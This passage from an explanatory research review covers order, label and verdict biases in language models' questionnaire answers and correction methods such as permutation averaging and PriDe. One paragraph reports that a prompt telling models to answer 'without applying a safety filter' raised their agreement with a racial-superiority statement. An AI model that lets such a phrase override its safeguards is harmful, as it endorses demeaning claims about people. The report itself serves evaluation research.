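where the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) and p is the probability of choosing the option. Suppose the layout adds 1 when an option comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes last. If the content leaves the model undecided, the option's probability is 73% in first place and 27% in last place. If the content alone would give it 99%, the probability is 99.6% in first place and 97.3% in last place. The same push moves one answer by 46 points and the other by about two. Zheng and colleagues make an equivalent assumption in the correction method they propose.

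The census questions used by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are an extreme case, because they ask about the sex or income of "this person" without describing the person. When the researchers averaged over the option orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options on every question. The content of the questions had almost no influence, so nearly all the differences between those models came from the layout.

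Questions with a correct answer that the model can work out are at the other extreme. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the Law School Admission Test. GPT-5 scored 98.8% with the options in their original order and 98.7% with them shuffled. It got three questions right only in the original order and two only in the shuffled order.

Two much smaller models scored between 57% and 63%. Shuffling changed whether they were right on 30% and 25% of questions, but barely changed their overall accuracy. Much of this instability was probably chance, since they gave the same answer in all five runs of the same prompt on only 35% and 45% of questions. Neither model showed a significant preference for any letter. Uncertainty therefore makes an answer easier to change, but doesn't by itself create a preference for A or for the first line.

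Layout can affect a model's answers even when a question has a correct answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers to MMLU questions through the four positions and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions. The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so the gap combines the effects of letter and position. The table shows four of their eight models, without a separate reasoning mode.

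| Model | Gap when answering directly | Gap when told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 points | 5.1 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 points | 2.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 points | 1.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

Thinking step by step reduced the gap in six of the eight models, and a full reasoning mode reduced it further in DeepSeek-V3.2. But GPT-5.2 still had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese when told to think step by step. These results matter for questionnaires because researchers usually tell the model to reply with only a label, which is closest to the direct condition. Opinion questions also have no correct answer to work towards, so thinking for longer may help less. In Huang's moral dilemmas, reasoning reduced some biases but not others.

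The comparison between exams and opinions is still indirect, because different researchers used different models and prompts. Tjuatja and colleagues tested the idea on opinion questions alone. For each question, they measured a model's uncertainty by the *normalized entropy* of its 50 answers,

−(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log n,

where pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i and n is the number of options. This is 0 if all the answers are the same and 1 if they are spread evenly. In seven of the nine models, entropy was unrelated to the size of the shifts. In the other two, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, questions with higher entropy showed larger shifts, but the correlations were weak, between 0.2 and 0.5.

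This is weak evidence against the explanation. The test covered five kinds of change to a question, only one of which was option order. The entropy also came from a single layout, so a model that always answers A would count as completely certain. Measuring entropy after averaging over several orders would be a better test, because that model would then correctly count as undecided.

### What tuning adds and removes

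Instruction tuning improved binding in the models that Robinson and colleagues tested, yet Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found about as much bias toward A in tuned models as in base models. The type of question may explain the difference. Robinson and colleagues used science questions, where tuning could help a model find and label the right answer. A question about an unknown person's sex has no right answer, so a preference for A from before tuning could still determine the response.

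Tuning can also make a model more sensitive to how a question is written. Tjuatja and colleagues found that the chat versions of Llama 2 reacted less than the base versions to changes that sway people, such as leading wording, but more to typing errors and scrambled letters. When both versions shifted significantly, the chat version usually shifted further, and the average effect was 81% larger.

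One possible source of new preferences is the *reward model*, which scores answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce high-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found position bias in strong reward models and argues that training could pass it on to chatbots. Confirming this would require comparing chatbots trained with biased and unbiased reward models.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced a related effect through training. They added misleading hints, such as "I think the answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and looked for the attention heads that made models switch to the hinted letter. In three of the five models, resetting eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Most base models already followed hints in plain text. Fine-tuning a base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary chat examples, none containing hints,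 made it follow them in chat format too.

The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The effect also varied with the training recipe. Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and another developer's Tulu 3 share the same base model, but a hint raised the probability of the hinted answer by about 15 percentage points less in Meta's version. A hint is different from an option's position, and Gupta, Zhang and Jin did not test whether the same heads cause layout effects. Their results show, however, that routine tuning can unintentionally change how strongly a model favors a letter.

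### Which explanations apply to current models?

The effect of content has the best support in recent models. Shuffling the options barely changed GPT-5's LSAT answers, and in most of the models Li and colleagues tested, the gaps shrank when the model worked through the question first. The explanation is plausible for opinion questions but has not been tested directly on them. The evidence on binding is also recent, but the studies of internal mechanisms cover only small open models, and none links a binding failure to a shift in a questionnaire score.

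Almost all the evidence for the letter-frequency explanation comes from old models. Label preferences persist in newer models, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's sizeable letter effect in Huang's experiment shows, but their cause may have changed. Preferences on numbered scales are even less well understood. Meyer and colleagues' models leaned towards opposite ends of the scale, which neither the frequency of the numbers nor acquiescence would easily explain.

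None of this explains verdict attachment, the preference for one verdict that remains after letters and positions are balanced. Random binding errors don't explain it either, because they would not favour one verdict. The cause could be tuning or how the model interprets "approve" and "oppose", but no experiment has yet distinguished between these possibilities.

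## How do counterbalancing and permutation averaging work?

Counterbalancing means presenting each item equally often in opposed layouts, so that a preference for one layout raises the score in some presentations and lowers it in others. Permutation averaging applies this idea to the order of the options. The researcher asks the same item with the options in several orders, matches each answer to the content of the chosen option, and averages the results. This requires only the model's replies, so it also works with the many commercial models that return only text. According to *GYROval* (2026), which presents a benchmark of cultural values, reordering the options is the only workable remedy for such models.

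### The procedure

1. Choose the layouts before collecting any answers. A preference can cancel only if the layouts set it against itself.
2. Ask each layout in a new conversation. A model that can see its previous answer may simply repeat it.
3. Map every answer back to its content. If line B is "Never" in one order and "Always" in another, the reply "B" has two different meanings.
4. Average the results for each content, then calculate the questionnaire score.
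5. Report the score under each layout and the flip rate as well as the average.

The mapping is easiest to get wrong on numbered scales. If the researcher reverses a five-point list and renumbers it from the top, they must subtract each answer from 6. If each number stays with its original wording, the answers need no conversion.

The spread matters because a model that scores 3.0 in both layouts has the same average as one that scores 2.0 in one and 4.0 in the other. Part of the spread is chance, so the researcher should also ask at least one layout twice. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, did this with three recent OpenAI models on exam questions. GPT-6 Luna changed 16.8% of its answers when asked again in the same order and 21.0% when asked in a different order. The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra were 6.2% and 6.7%, and those for GPT-6.1 Sol were 1.7% and 1.6%. Without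 the repeat, almost all of this instability would have looked like an order effect.

The flip rate doesn't show where the changed answers went. Ok and colleagues proved that, if every option occupies every position equally often,

unevenness of all answers = flip rate × unevenness of the answers to questions that flip,

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the shares of answers that fall on each position. Questions that never flip contribute nothing, because their answers follow the chosen content through every position.

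Suppose one model flips on 40% of four-option questions and chooses the first line 40% of the time on those questions. Another flips on only 8% but always chooses the first line on those. If their other answers are spread evenly across the four lines, both models choose the first line 31% of the time overall. Ok and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both how often a model flips and how often it chooses the first line when it flips. Neither measure requires the question to have a correct answer, so both also work for opinion questionnaires.

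### Choosing the orders

A set of k options has k! possible orders (k × (k − 1) × … × 1), which is 24 for four options, 120 for five and 5,040 for seven. The table compares four designs for a five-option item and gives the number of model calls each requires for a 300-item inventory, with one answer per order.

| Design | Orders per item | Calls for 300 items | What it balances | What it leaves unbalanced |
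|---|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 120 | 36,000 | Positions, neighbours and which of two options comes first | Nothing about the order |
| Cyclic orders | 5 | 1,500 | Positions | Neighbours and which of two options comes first |
| Forward plus reverse | 2 | 600 | Which of two options comes first | Positions, since the middle option never moves |
| Random order per call | 1 | 300 | Everything, on average over many calls | The order of each single item |

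The cyclic orders of ABCD are ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option occupies each position once, but A comes directly before B in three of the four orders, and B never comes directly before A. This imbalance can matter because neighbouring options can affect each other. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, moved the wrong option most similar to the correct one. Claude 3 Haiku chose it 43.6% of the time when the two were adjacent and 33.4% when they were apart. These percentages appear to be shares of the model's errors.

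A cyclic average also depends on the starting order. Zhang (2026) points out in *IJev* that the k! orders of k options fall into (k − 1)! groups, each containing the rotations of one order, and that a cyclic average covers only one group. Three options have two groups (XYZ, YZX, ZXY; and XZY, ZYX, YXZ), and five options have 24.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, compared the average over the rotations of the original order with the average over the rotations of its reverse on four-option questions. For the small open model Qwen3 0.6B, the two averages had different top answers on 19% of questions, compared with 42% for two single orders without averaging. For Qwen3 1.7B, the figures were 15% and 28%. Cyclic averaging removed about half of the disagreement in both models.

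With four options, a better set of orders needs no extra runs. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB form a balanced Latin square, which puts every option once in each position and once directly before each of the others. Items with an odd number of options generally need twice as many orders as options, so a five-option item would take ten.

Sorting the options alphabetically before every call would reduce the flip rate to zero, because every shuffled list would become the same list, but the model would still favour the option that came first alphabetically. Zhang's method also starts from a fixed order. It then sorts the options by the model's averaged answer, averages over the rotations of the new order, and repeats. After 20 rounds, it averages the results of all the rounds.

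Zhang tested it on five sets of questions with correct answers. Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy averaged 50.1% with a single order, 54.4% with one cyclic average and a correction for label preferences, and 56.2% with the repeated method. For a 20-option question, the repeated method takes 400 listwise readings instead of 20.

Drawing a random order for each call requires no extra calls. Over many items, the order effects largely cancel in the questionnaire's average, but each item's answer is still affected by the order in which its options appeared. If the researcher asks every item 25 times anyway, drawing a new order each time also balances the orders fairly well within each item. The researcher should record the orders, because without them nobody can check later whether position affected the answers.

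Correcting a strong preference for one line takes the full cycle of orders, because the preference cancels only after every option has appeared on that line. Averaging over four orders raised the accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B from 49.4% to 54.8%, and the second order alone provided 3.5 points of the gain. Khan and colleagues also tested a version with its weights rounded to four bits to save memory, which chose line A 78% of the time. Its accuracy rose 12.6 points with four orders and was still improving at the fourth.

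### A three-option example

Suppose that, based on content alone, a model gives options X, Y and Z weights of 5, 3 and 2, so it would choose them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 if layout had no effect. Suppose also that listing an option first doubles its weight. In the order XYZ, the weights become 10, 3 and 2, and the probability of choosing X is 10/15, or 0.667.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
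| Order XYZ | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| Order YZX | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.154 |
| Order ZXY | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| Average of the probabilities | 0.489 | 0.304 | 0.207 |
| Average of the logarithms, renormalised | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |

The top answer changes to Y in the second order. Averaging the probabilities across the three orders restores X to first place and nearly recovers the original preferences. The match isn't exact because doubling a weight of 5 raises the total more than doubling a weight of 2. The three orders therefore have different totals (15, 13 and 12), and the same doubling changes the probabilities by different amounts.

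Averaging the logarithms recovers the preferences exactly. It is equivalent to multiplying an option's three probabilities and taking the cube root:

- X: (10 × 5 × 5) / (15 × 13 × 12)
- Y: (3 × 6 × 3) / (15 × 13 × 12)
- Z: (2 × 2 × 4) / (15 × 13 × 12)

Each option came first in one ordering, so the doubling appears once in each numerator. The numerators are 2 × 5³, 2 × 3³ and 2 × 2³, and all three fractions have the same denominator. Their cube roots are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, so dividing each by their sum gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

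This works only if the layout multiplies an option's weight by a fixed amount. Suppose instead that the model ignores the content a fifth of the time and picks whichever option is listed first. Averaging the probabilities then gives 0.467, 0.307 and 0.227, and averaging the logarithms gives 0.476, 0.306 and 0.218. Both sets of results are closer together than the true preferences.

Logarithms also require a probability above zero for every option. If the model returns only text, the researcher must average counts of its answers instead. A model that always gave its most likely answer would reply X, Y and X in the three orders, which would suggest probabilities of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

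Khan and colleagues compared averaging probabilities, averaging their logarithms and taking a majority vote over four orders. The three methods had similar accuracy. The two groups of rotations gave different answers least often when logarithms were averaged. For the four-bit model, the answers differed on 27% of questions with this method, compared with 31% for averaging probabilities and 33% for voting.

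### Why agreement scales have only two natural orders

The options on an agreement scale form a sequence, which only the original order and its reverse preserve. Even a rotation that starts from the midpoint breaks it, giving "Neither, Agree, Strongly agree, Strongly disagree, Disagree", with the two extremes side by side. If the model's answer then changes, the cause could be the unusual order of the list rather than the position of any option.

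Liu and colleagues kept the usual order from agreement to disagreement in their main test. They argue that most questionnaires use it, so any position effect can count as part of how people communicate in practice. This is reasonable for simulating an ordinary survey, but it leaves the position effect in the score when the goal is to measure a model's attitudes.

Reversing the list cancels some preferences but not others. Let bᵢ be the amount that line i adds to the logarithm of an option's weight. On a five-point scale, reversal moves an option from line i to line 6 − i, so over the two orders it receives an average of

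(bᵢ + b₆₋ᵢ) / 2.

If b falls steadily from the top line to the bottom (2, 1, 0, −1, −2), this average is zero for every option. If the model favours only the middle line, the neutral option keeps the full preference because it is on that line in both orders. If the model favours only the first line, each extreme option receives half the preference.

The table shows the effect on a score. Without any layout preference, this model would choose the five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 20%, 40% and 20%, which gives a mean score of 3.55.

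| Layout preference | Mean, "strongly disagree" first | Mean, "strongly agree" first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.55 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| Each line has 1.2 times the weight of the next | 3.31 | 3.76 | 3.54 |
| First line has double weight | 3.43 | 3.79 | 3.61 |
| Third line has double weight | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.46 |
| First and last lines have double weight | 3.68 | 3.68 | 3.68 |

In the last two rows, the score is wrong, but reversing the scale doesn't change it. A reversal test would therefore miss the preference for the middle that Rupprecht and colleagues found on an eleven-point scale.

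Ok and colleagues confirmed the pattern by adding artificial letter preferences to models' probabilities on four-option exam questions. They then multiplied each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order, which is equivalent to averaging the logarithms. An added preference that changed steadily from the first letter to the last had no effect on the combined answers, while an added preference for the outer letters remained almost in full. About half of the variation across letters in the models' own preferences, measured as a standard deviation, also remained. Few of those preferences changed steadily from the first letter to the last.

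To check for a preference for the middle option, a researcher could also give a small sample of items in rotated orders, or compare scales with and without a midpoint. Both checks would be rough because they change more than the neutral option's position. Reversing the list doesn't remove acquiescence either, because that requires reverse-keyed statements.

### Estimating the bias and dividing it out

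Permutation averaging pays for several orders on every question. If the model has roughly the same preference for a letter on all questions, a researcher can estimate that preference on a few questions and correct the rest. Zheng and colleagues proposed this in 2023 under the name PriDe, short for "debiasing with prior estimation". The "prior" is the model's preference among the letters before it takes the content into account. PriDe assumes that

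observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × preference for the content beside it,

where ∝ means "proportional to". The letters stay in alphabetical order, so the prior combines label bias with position bias. To estimate it, the researcher asks a question in all its cyclic orders and calculates

prior for a letter ∝ exp(average of ln(observed probability of the letter) over the orders).

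This is the same calculation as in the three-option example, but with the probabilities grouped by letter instead of by content. Each letter is paired with each content once, so the contents contribute the same total to every letter, and rescaling the results to sum to one removes that contribution.

In that example, the option on line A had probabilities of 0.667, 0.462 and 0.333 in the three orders. Multiplying these and taking the cube root gives 0.468. The same calculation gives 0.234 for both B and C. Rescaling these three values to sum to 1 gives a prior of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which correctly gives the first line twice the weight of each other line.

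The researcher can now ask another question in a single order. Suppose the model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.462, 0.385 and 0.154. Dividing each by its prior gives 0.923, 1.538 and 0.615, which rescale to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. This changes the top answer from A to B.

Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior on 5% of the questions and applied the average of those estimates to the rest. With four options, this takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15 prompts per question, compared with 4 for cyclic averaging. On the school science questions in ARC, their method reduced the spread of accuracy across letters by 5.6 points and raised accuracy by 1.3 points, averaged over their 20 models. Cyclic averaging on every question reduced the spread by 8.6 points and raised accuracy by 5.7.

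The method needs the model's probabilities. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not provide them, so Zheng and colleagues estimated them by sampling 100 answers, which removes much of the method's efficiency unless the study needs many samples anyway. The prior must also apply to questions other than those used to estimate it. It transferred reasonably well between exam subjects, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different, and Zheng and colleagues recommend estimating the prior again for a new kind of question.

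Ok and colleagues compared PriDe with the forward-and-reverse method on 41 versions of open models. They measured how much accuracy changed when they moved all the correct answers from one letter to another. The average change was 16.7 points without a correction, 9.6 with PriDe, 8.2 with reversal and 5.3 with both. However, PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it stopped 3.5% of questions from flipping but caused another 2.7% to flip. Reversal removed about a third of the flips.

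PriDe's single average prior may not fit a question on which the model has an unusual letter preference. This matters less for a questionnaire average than for individual answers, because shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average. A consistent lean towards one letter does not cancel, so PriDe could improve the total score while leaving many item scores unreliable.

In principle, PriDe could also correct a preference for the middle line, which reversal does not correct. But the researcher would have to estimate that preference from lists in which the middle option moves, and moving it puts an agreement scale out of order. They would then have to assume that the preference is the same when the scale is in order.

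### Later methods and the access they need

The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that combines rotation with dividing out a prior. On two tasks with 20 options, it reduced the flip rate from 33% to 14% and 18%. But on a larger set of 46,320 decisions, the most accurate version used rotation alone, so dividing out the prior does not always help.

*CalibraEval* (2024) applies a similar idea to judge models that compare two texts. It learns a correction to the probabilities that makes the verdict depend less on which text comes first. Learning the correction doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts. *CalibraEval* reports less bias and higher accuracy on average.

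Later tests gave mixed results. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, measured how often Llama 3.1 8B gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places. On the MT-Bench comparisons, CalibraEval raised this share from 25.2% to 42.1%, and PriDe raised it to 46.2%. On JudgeBench, which is harder, each method lowered it from 34.8% to about 16%.

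PA-GRPO trains a model to answer consistently when the options are reordered. The model answers each multiple-choice training question under the four rotations of its options and one reversed order. The reversed order is included because rotations keep most options next to the same neighbours. An answer earns one reward for being correct and another for matching the content the model chose most often across the five orders.

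After PA-GRPO training, Llama's verdicts on MT-Bench agreed 88.0% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same tasks, without the comparison between orders, had already reached 80.6%, so comparing orders accounted for less than half of the improvement. On a short version of the MMLU exam, the average share of orders that gave the model's most common answer was 68.9% before training, 77.9% after ordinary training and 81.9% after PA-GRPO, so comparing orders added about half as much as on MT-Bench.

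| Method | Access needed | Extra cost when asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation averaging | Text replies | One call for each additional order |
| PriDe | Probabilities, or many sampled answers | About 15% with four options |
| CalibraEval | Probabilities | Fitting the correction |
| PA-GRPO | Model weights and questions with correct answers | None after training |

Researchers have used permutation averaging on questions without a correct answer, including the census questions and set comparisons described earlier. The tests of PriDe, CalibraEval and PA-GRPO all used questions with reference answers. PriDe and CalibraEval do not need those answers to calculate their corrections, so a researcher could apply them to an opinion questionnaire. But the researcher could not use accuracy to tell whether the correction had helped, and would have to check it against results from a full set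 of permutations on some of the items.

PA-GRPO is harder to adapt because, without correct answers, it would reward only consistency, which could reinforce whichever answer the layout had made most common. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) proposes another training method that needs no correct answers and directly reduces disagreement across all option orders. Training can help a developer build a model that is less sensitive to layout, but it cannot correct an existing version's score because retraining produces a different model.

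Questionnaires also pose a problem for methods that estimate the prior by averaging over many questions in a single order, as Zhang's does within each rotation. Exam questions have different options, so the effect of their content largely averages out, but on an agreement scale the first line might be "strongly agree" for every item. If the model really agrees with most of the statements, the average will show a strong preference for that line, and dividing by it will remove the model's attitude along with the bias.

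## What errors remain after averaging?

A model that always picks the first option on a five-point scale scores 5 when the list starts with "strongly agree" and 1 when it starts with "strongly disagree". Averaging the two orders gives 3, the same score as a model that considers every statement and has no opinion on any. Averaging removes the lean towards either end, but a score of 3 is not evidence of a moderate attitude. Averaging can also make a real attitude look weaker, and it does not remove a bias that every layout shares.

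### Indifference that looks like moderation

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements with a four-point agreement scale, and it scores respondents from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The study tested eight open models in four layouts, reversing the list, the labels, both or neither. In the usual layout, a model that always chose the first option would score about +4.36 on the social axis and look clearly authoritarian. Its average scores over the four layouts would be zero on both axes, making it look like a centrist.

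The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, landed near the centre. To find out why, Debevc and colleagues counted how often its most likely answer to a statement was one of the two outer options ("strongly agree" or "strongly disagree"), and how often that answer was libertarian-left, the direction in which earlier studies had placed most chatbots. A model whose answers didn't depend on the statements would score 50% on the second measure.

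| Model and instruction | Outer options (economic / social) | Libertarian-left answers (economic / social) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, no role | 79% / 78% | 50% / 50% |
| Gemma 3 27B, no role | 61% / 57% | 71% / 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, told to be a centrist | 21% / 26% | 64% / 71% |

Gemma 3 1B mostly gave strong answers, but their direction was no better than chance. The larger model's centrist answers look much more like moderation, because it usually chose the milder options and still responded to the content. Debevc and colleagues add that larger models may score further from the centre because they answer more consistently rather than because they hold stronger views.

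An older example is the census study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, in which the base models' answers were close to uniform after averaging over option orders. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not much more like the population's. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only 6 of 25 questions.

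Near-uniform answers also distort comparisons with human groups, because they look most similar to the answers of whichever group responds most evenly. Earlier research on American opinion surveys found that base models best matched people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, and Protestant or Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that these groups' answers were the closest to uniform within their categories, so the match could be explained without considering whose opinions were in the training data.

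One safeguard is to run the same comparison on an artificial respondent with no opinions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used a synthetic model that always answers at the midpoint of the scale. Any group that appears closer than average to this model does so only because its members avoid extreme answers. A real model's similarity to a group can count as shared values only if its pattern of similarities differs from the synthetic model's.

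Another safeguard is to let the model say that it has no preference. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) added the options "equal preference" and "depends" to questions about models' stated preferences, the 24 models chose one of them between 48.2% and 100% of the time. A forced choice would have recorded all those answers as preferences. However, some people choose the middle category because they do not want to reveal their attitude, according to research cited in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025), which left that category out of its own analysis.

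### How averaging compresses a real leaning

Even a model that responds to the content can end up with a score too close to neutral. Huang describes a choice between two answers with

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s).

Here p₊ is the probability that the model endorses a course of action when the layout pulls towards endorsing it, and p₋ is the probability when the layout pulls the other way. The other symbols are:

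- θ (theta), the model's leaning, from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour)
- m, the strength of the pull, in the same units as θ
- s, how gradually the answers change as the leaning changes (a small s means that even a slight leaning gives nearly the same answer every time)
- σ (sigma), the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability.

With no pull from the layout, a model with θ/s = 1 endorses the action with probability σ(1) = 0.731. If the pull is strong, with m/s = 3, the two layouts give probabilities of σ(4) = 0.982 and σ(−2) = 0.119. The pull therefore lowers the averaged score from 0.731 to 0.551, even though the model's leaning is the same.

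This happens because a probability cannot rise above 1. The favourable layout adds only 0.251 to the original 0.731, while the unfavourable one subtracts 0.612. The table gives the average over both layouts for other values.

| Leaning (θ/s) | No pull | m/s = 1 | m/s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.551 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.842 | 0.631 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.865 |

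In general,

average = ½ + ½ × sinh(θ/s) / (cosh(θ/s) + cosh(m/s)),

where sinh and cosh are the hyperbolic sine and cosine. The pull appears only in the denominator, and cosh grows with the size of the pull in either direction. A stronger pull therefore moves the average towards ½ but never past it, so the average still shows which way the model leans, but not how far.

A pull of 3 is larger than Huang's estimates for most models. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, the pull of the word "no" was about 1.1 times s, which would reduce 0.731 to 0.683. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was above 2, but Huang treats only its direction as reliable.

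Averaging the log-odds (4 and −2) would give 1, which corresponds to the original probability of 0.731. But like the averaging of logarithms described earlier, this requires the model's probabilities. If a researcher instead collected 25 text replies in the favourable layout, all 25 would be endorsements about 64% of the time, and the average couldn't be computed because the log-odds of 100% are infinite.

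Rating scales have the same problem at their ends. If a model's own answer is 4 out of 5 and the layout shifts it by two points, one direction gives 2 and the other gives 5, because the scale stops there. The average is then 3.5 rather than 4. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026), which used a moral values questionnaire, warns that the midpoint between the two directions is the wrong centre if the bias is not symmetric. The paper reports the midpoint only as a secondary result, partly because each direction was run once and the midpoint's error could not be estimated.

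Compression also makes it hard to show that a model is neutral. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of opposing statements about US–China relations and scored agreement from −2 to +2. One pair was about whether an American commitment to defend Taiwan would do more to preserve stability or to undermine it. Mistral Small tended to agree with both versions, averaging +1.22. When the scores for the reversed statements were flipped, its average was +0.045, and the researchers called it "genuinely neutral". Mistral's agreement with the two versions did cancel out, but a model that already agrees with both has little room to agree more with the one it favours, so a mild leaning could have nearly disappeared from the average.

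### Biases that every layout shares

A model that always picks "strongly disagree", whatever its position or label, scores +4.36 on the social axis of the Political Compass in all four layouts, so averaging them leaves the score unchanged. The questionnaire's statements are not balanced either, because agreeing moves the social score in the same direction on 31 of the 43 that count towards it. Verdict attachment also remains after any reordering of "yes" and "no".

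The rest of the prompt can also bias the average if it stays the same in every layout. Debevc and colleagues varied the language, the instructions and the introductory text along with the layout. The choice among 14 languages often shifted a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. One introduction told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers, this introduction raised agreement with a statement of racial superiority by an average of 1.32 steps on a scale from 0 to 3, and agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20. These were the most striking cases, chosen after the results were known, but they show how much a single sentence can change the scores in every layout that contains it.

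### Reporting the layouts beside the average

The easiest remedy is to publish each layout's score and the flip rate with the average. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to answer as a liberal, its mean score was 0.48 in the original order and 0.26 in the reversed order. The pooled score would be about 0.37, which doesn't describe its answers in either order.

The flip rate can show instability even when the layouts have similar averages. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested every item in all three rotations of its three options. Using only one rotation would have changed the overall abstention rate by just 0.21 percentage points, but on 7.8% of items the response switched between abstaining and answering when the options moved.

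Both measures should be calculated separately for each item. Guey and colleagues measured agreement bias as half the difference between a model's scores on the original and reversed statements, and reported 0.22 for Mistral. That is far below Mistral's average agreement of 1.22, which is possible only if they averaged scores over topics before taking the difference. Agreeing counted as pro-American on some topics and pro-Chinese on others, so most of the bias cancelled out.

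The flip rate should also come from the original answers, because combining layouts makes answers more stable whether or not they are right. Ok and colleagues found that combining each order with its reverse raised accuracy on exam questions by 2.8 percentage points, but it also raised the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every order by 6.2 points.

### Graded ratings under many forms

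Reporting the layouts exposes a problem without correcting it. Huang therefore measured each model's leaning without any yes/no answers. The model rated how acceptable a course of action was, and in a separate conversation rated the alternative. The ratings used two number scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), both directions of the scale and three wordings, which makes 24 forms for the two courses together. Huang converted every rating to a number from 0 to 1 and calculated

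θ = average acceptability of the action − average acceptability of the alternative.

The subtraction cancels any tendency to give high ratings, and reversing the scale cancels any tendency to choose high numbers. Estimates from different forms still typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1, compared with yes/no biases of up to 0.9.

Most of that variation came from the form of the question. In the median configuration, chance differences between repeats accounted for about 10% of it, so repeating the same form would have reduced it little. The wording made the largest difference, and the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale made almost none.

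A neutral score is still ambiguous when ratings are graded, because a model that gave 7 to everything would have a θ of zero on every dilemma. No configuration in Huang's study did this, since each one's estimates spanned at least 1.35 of the 2 available units. If all of a model's ratings on a questionnaire fell near the middle, the spread of its estimates would not rule out such uniform answering.

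### Estimating the pull

Because θ was measured separately, Huang could fit m and s to the yes/no answers. The fit helps to explain why a model shows little bias. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a strong pull should have been visible, but the estimate was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three. Its average bias could be small because it clearly favoured one answer on the other 15, and the fit suggests sizeable pulls that might show up on more contested questions.

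Huang tested the method by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44 and the observed effect was −0.49; for position, the prediction was −0.37 and the observed effect was −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for word and 0.39 for position. Reusing the average from the old dilemmas would have predicted the position effect better. The fit is therefore more useful for diagnosing average bias than for correcting single answers. The test covered only one model.

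### Free-text answers

The last alternative is to remove the fixed options, as Huang did by having models state their decisions in their own words. The earlier results for these replies are encouraging: the two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and the median correlation with the graded ratings was 0.87. But compression would barely lower a correlation, so the 0.87 is weak evidence of how strong the leanings were.

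A classifier can have its own preference for a position or label, but Huang could test for one here. Swapping the order of the categories changed none of 2,257 classifications, and using neutral labels changed none of 1,123. All 159 disagreements between the classifiers were about whether the model had made a decision. Fixed options force every reply into a category, so this question doesn't arise. With free text, the researcher has to decide what counts as a commitment and how to score replies without one. In a check of 120 difficult cases, Huang agreed with one classifier on this point only 88% of the time and with the other only 78%.

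Having a model write out its answer before choosing an option can also change its score. Debevc and colleagues had models respond in free text and then choose the matching option. The choice matched the position stated in the text in 95.0% of the cases where both were clear, but in only 75.3% for Gemma 3 1B. Compared with direct multiple choice, scores in ordinary chat moved left by 0.65 points on the economic axis, a shift that could be due to chance. When the Qwen models reasoned first, their scores moved left by 1.91 points. These estimates are rough because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the methods. The comparison doesn't show which score is closer to the model's attitude.

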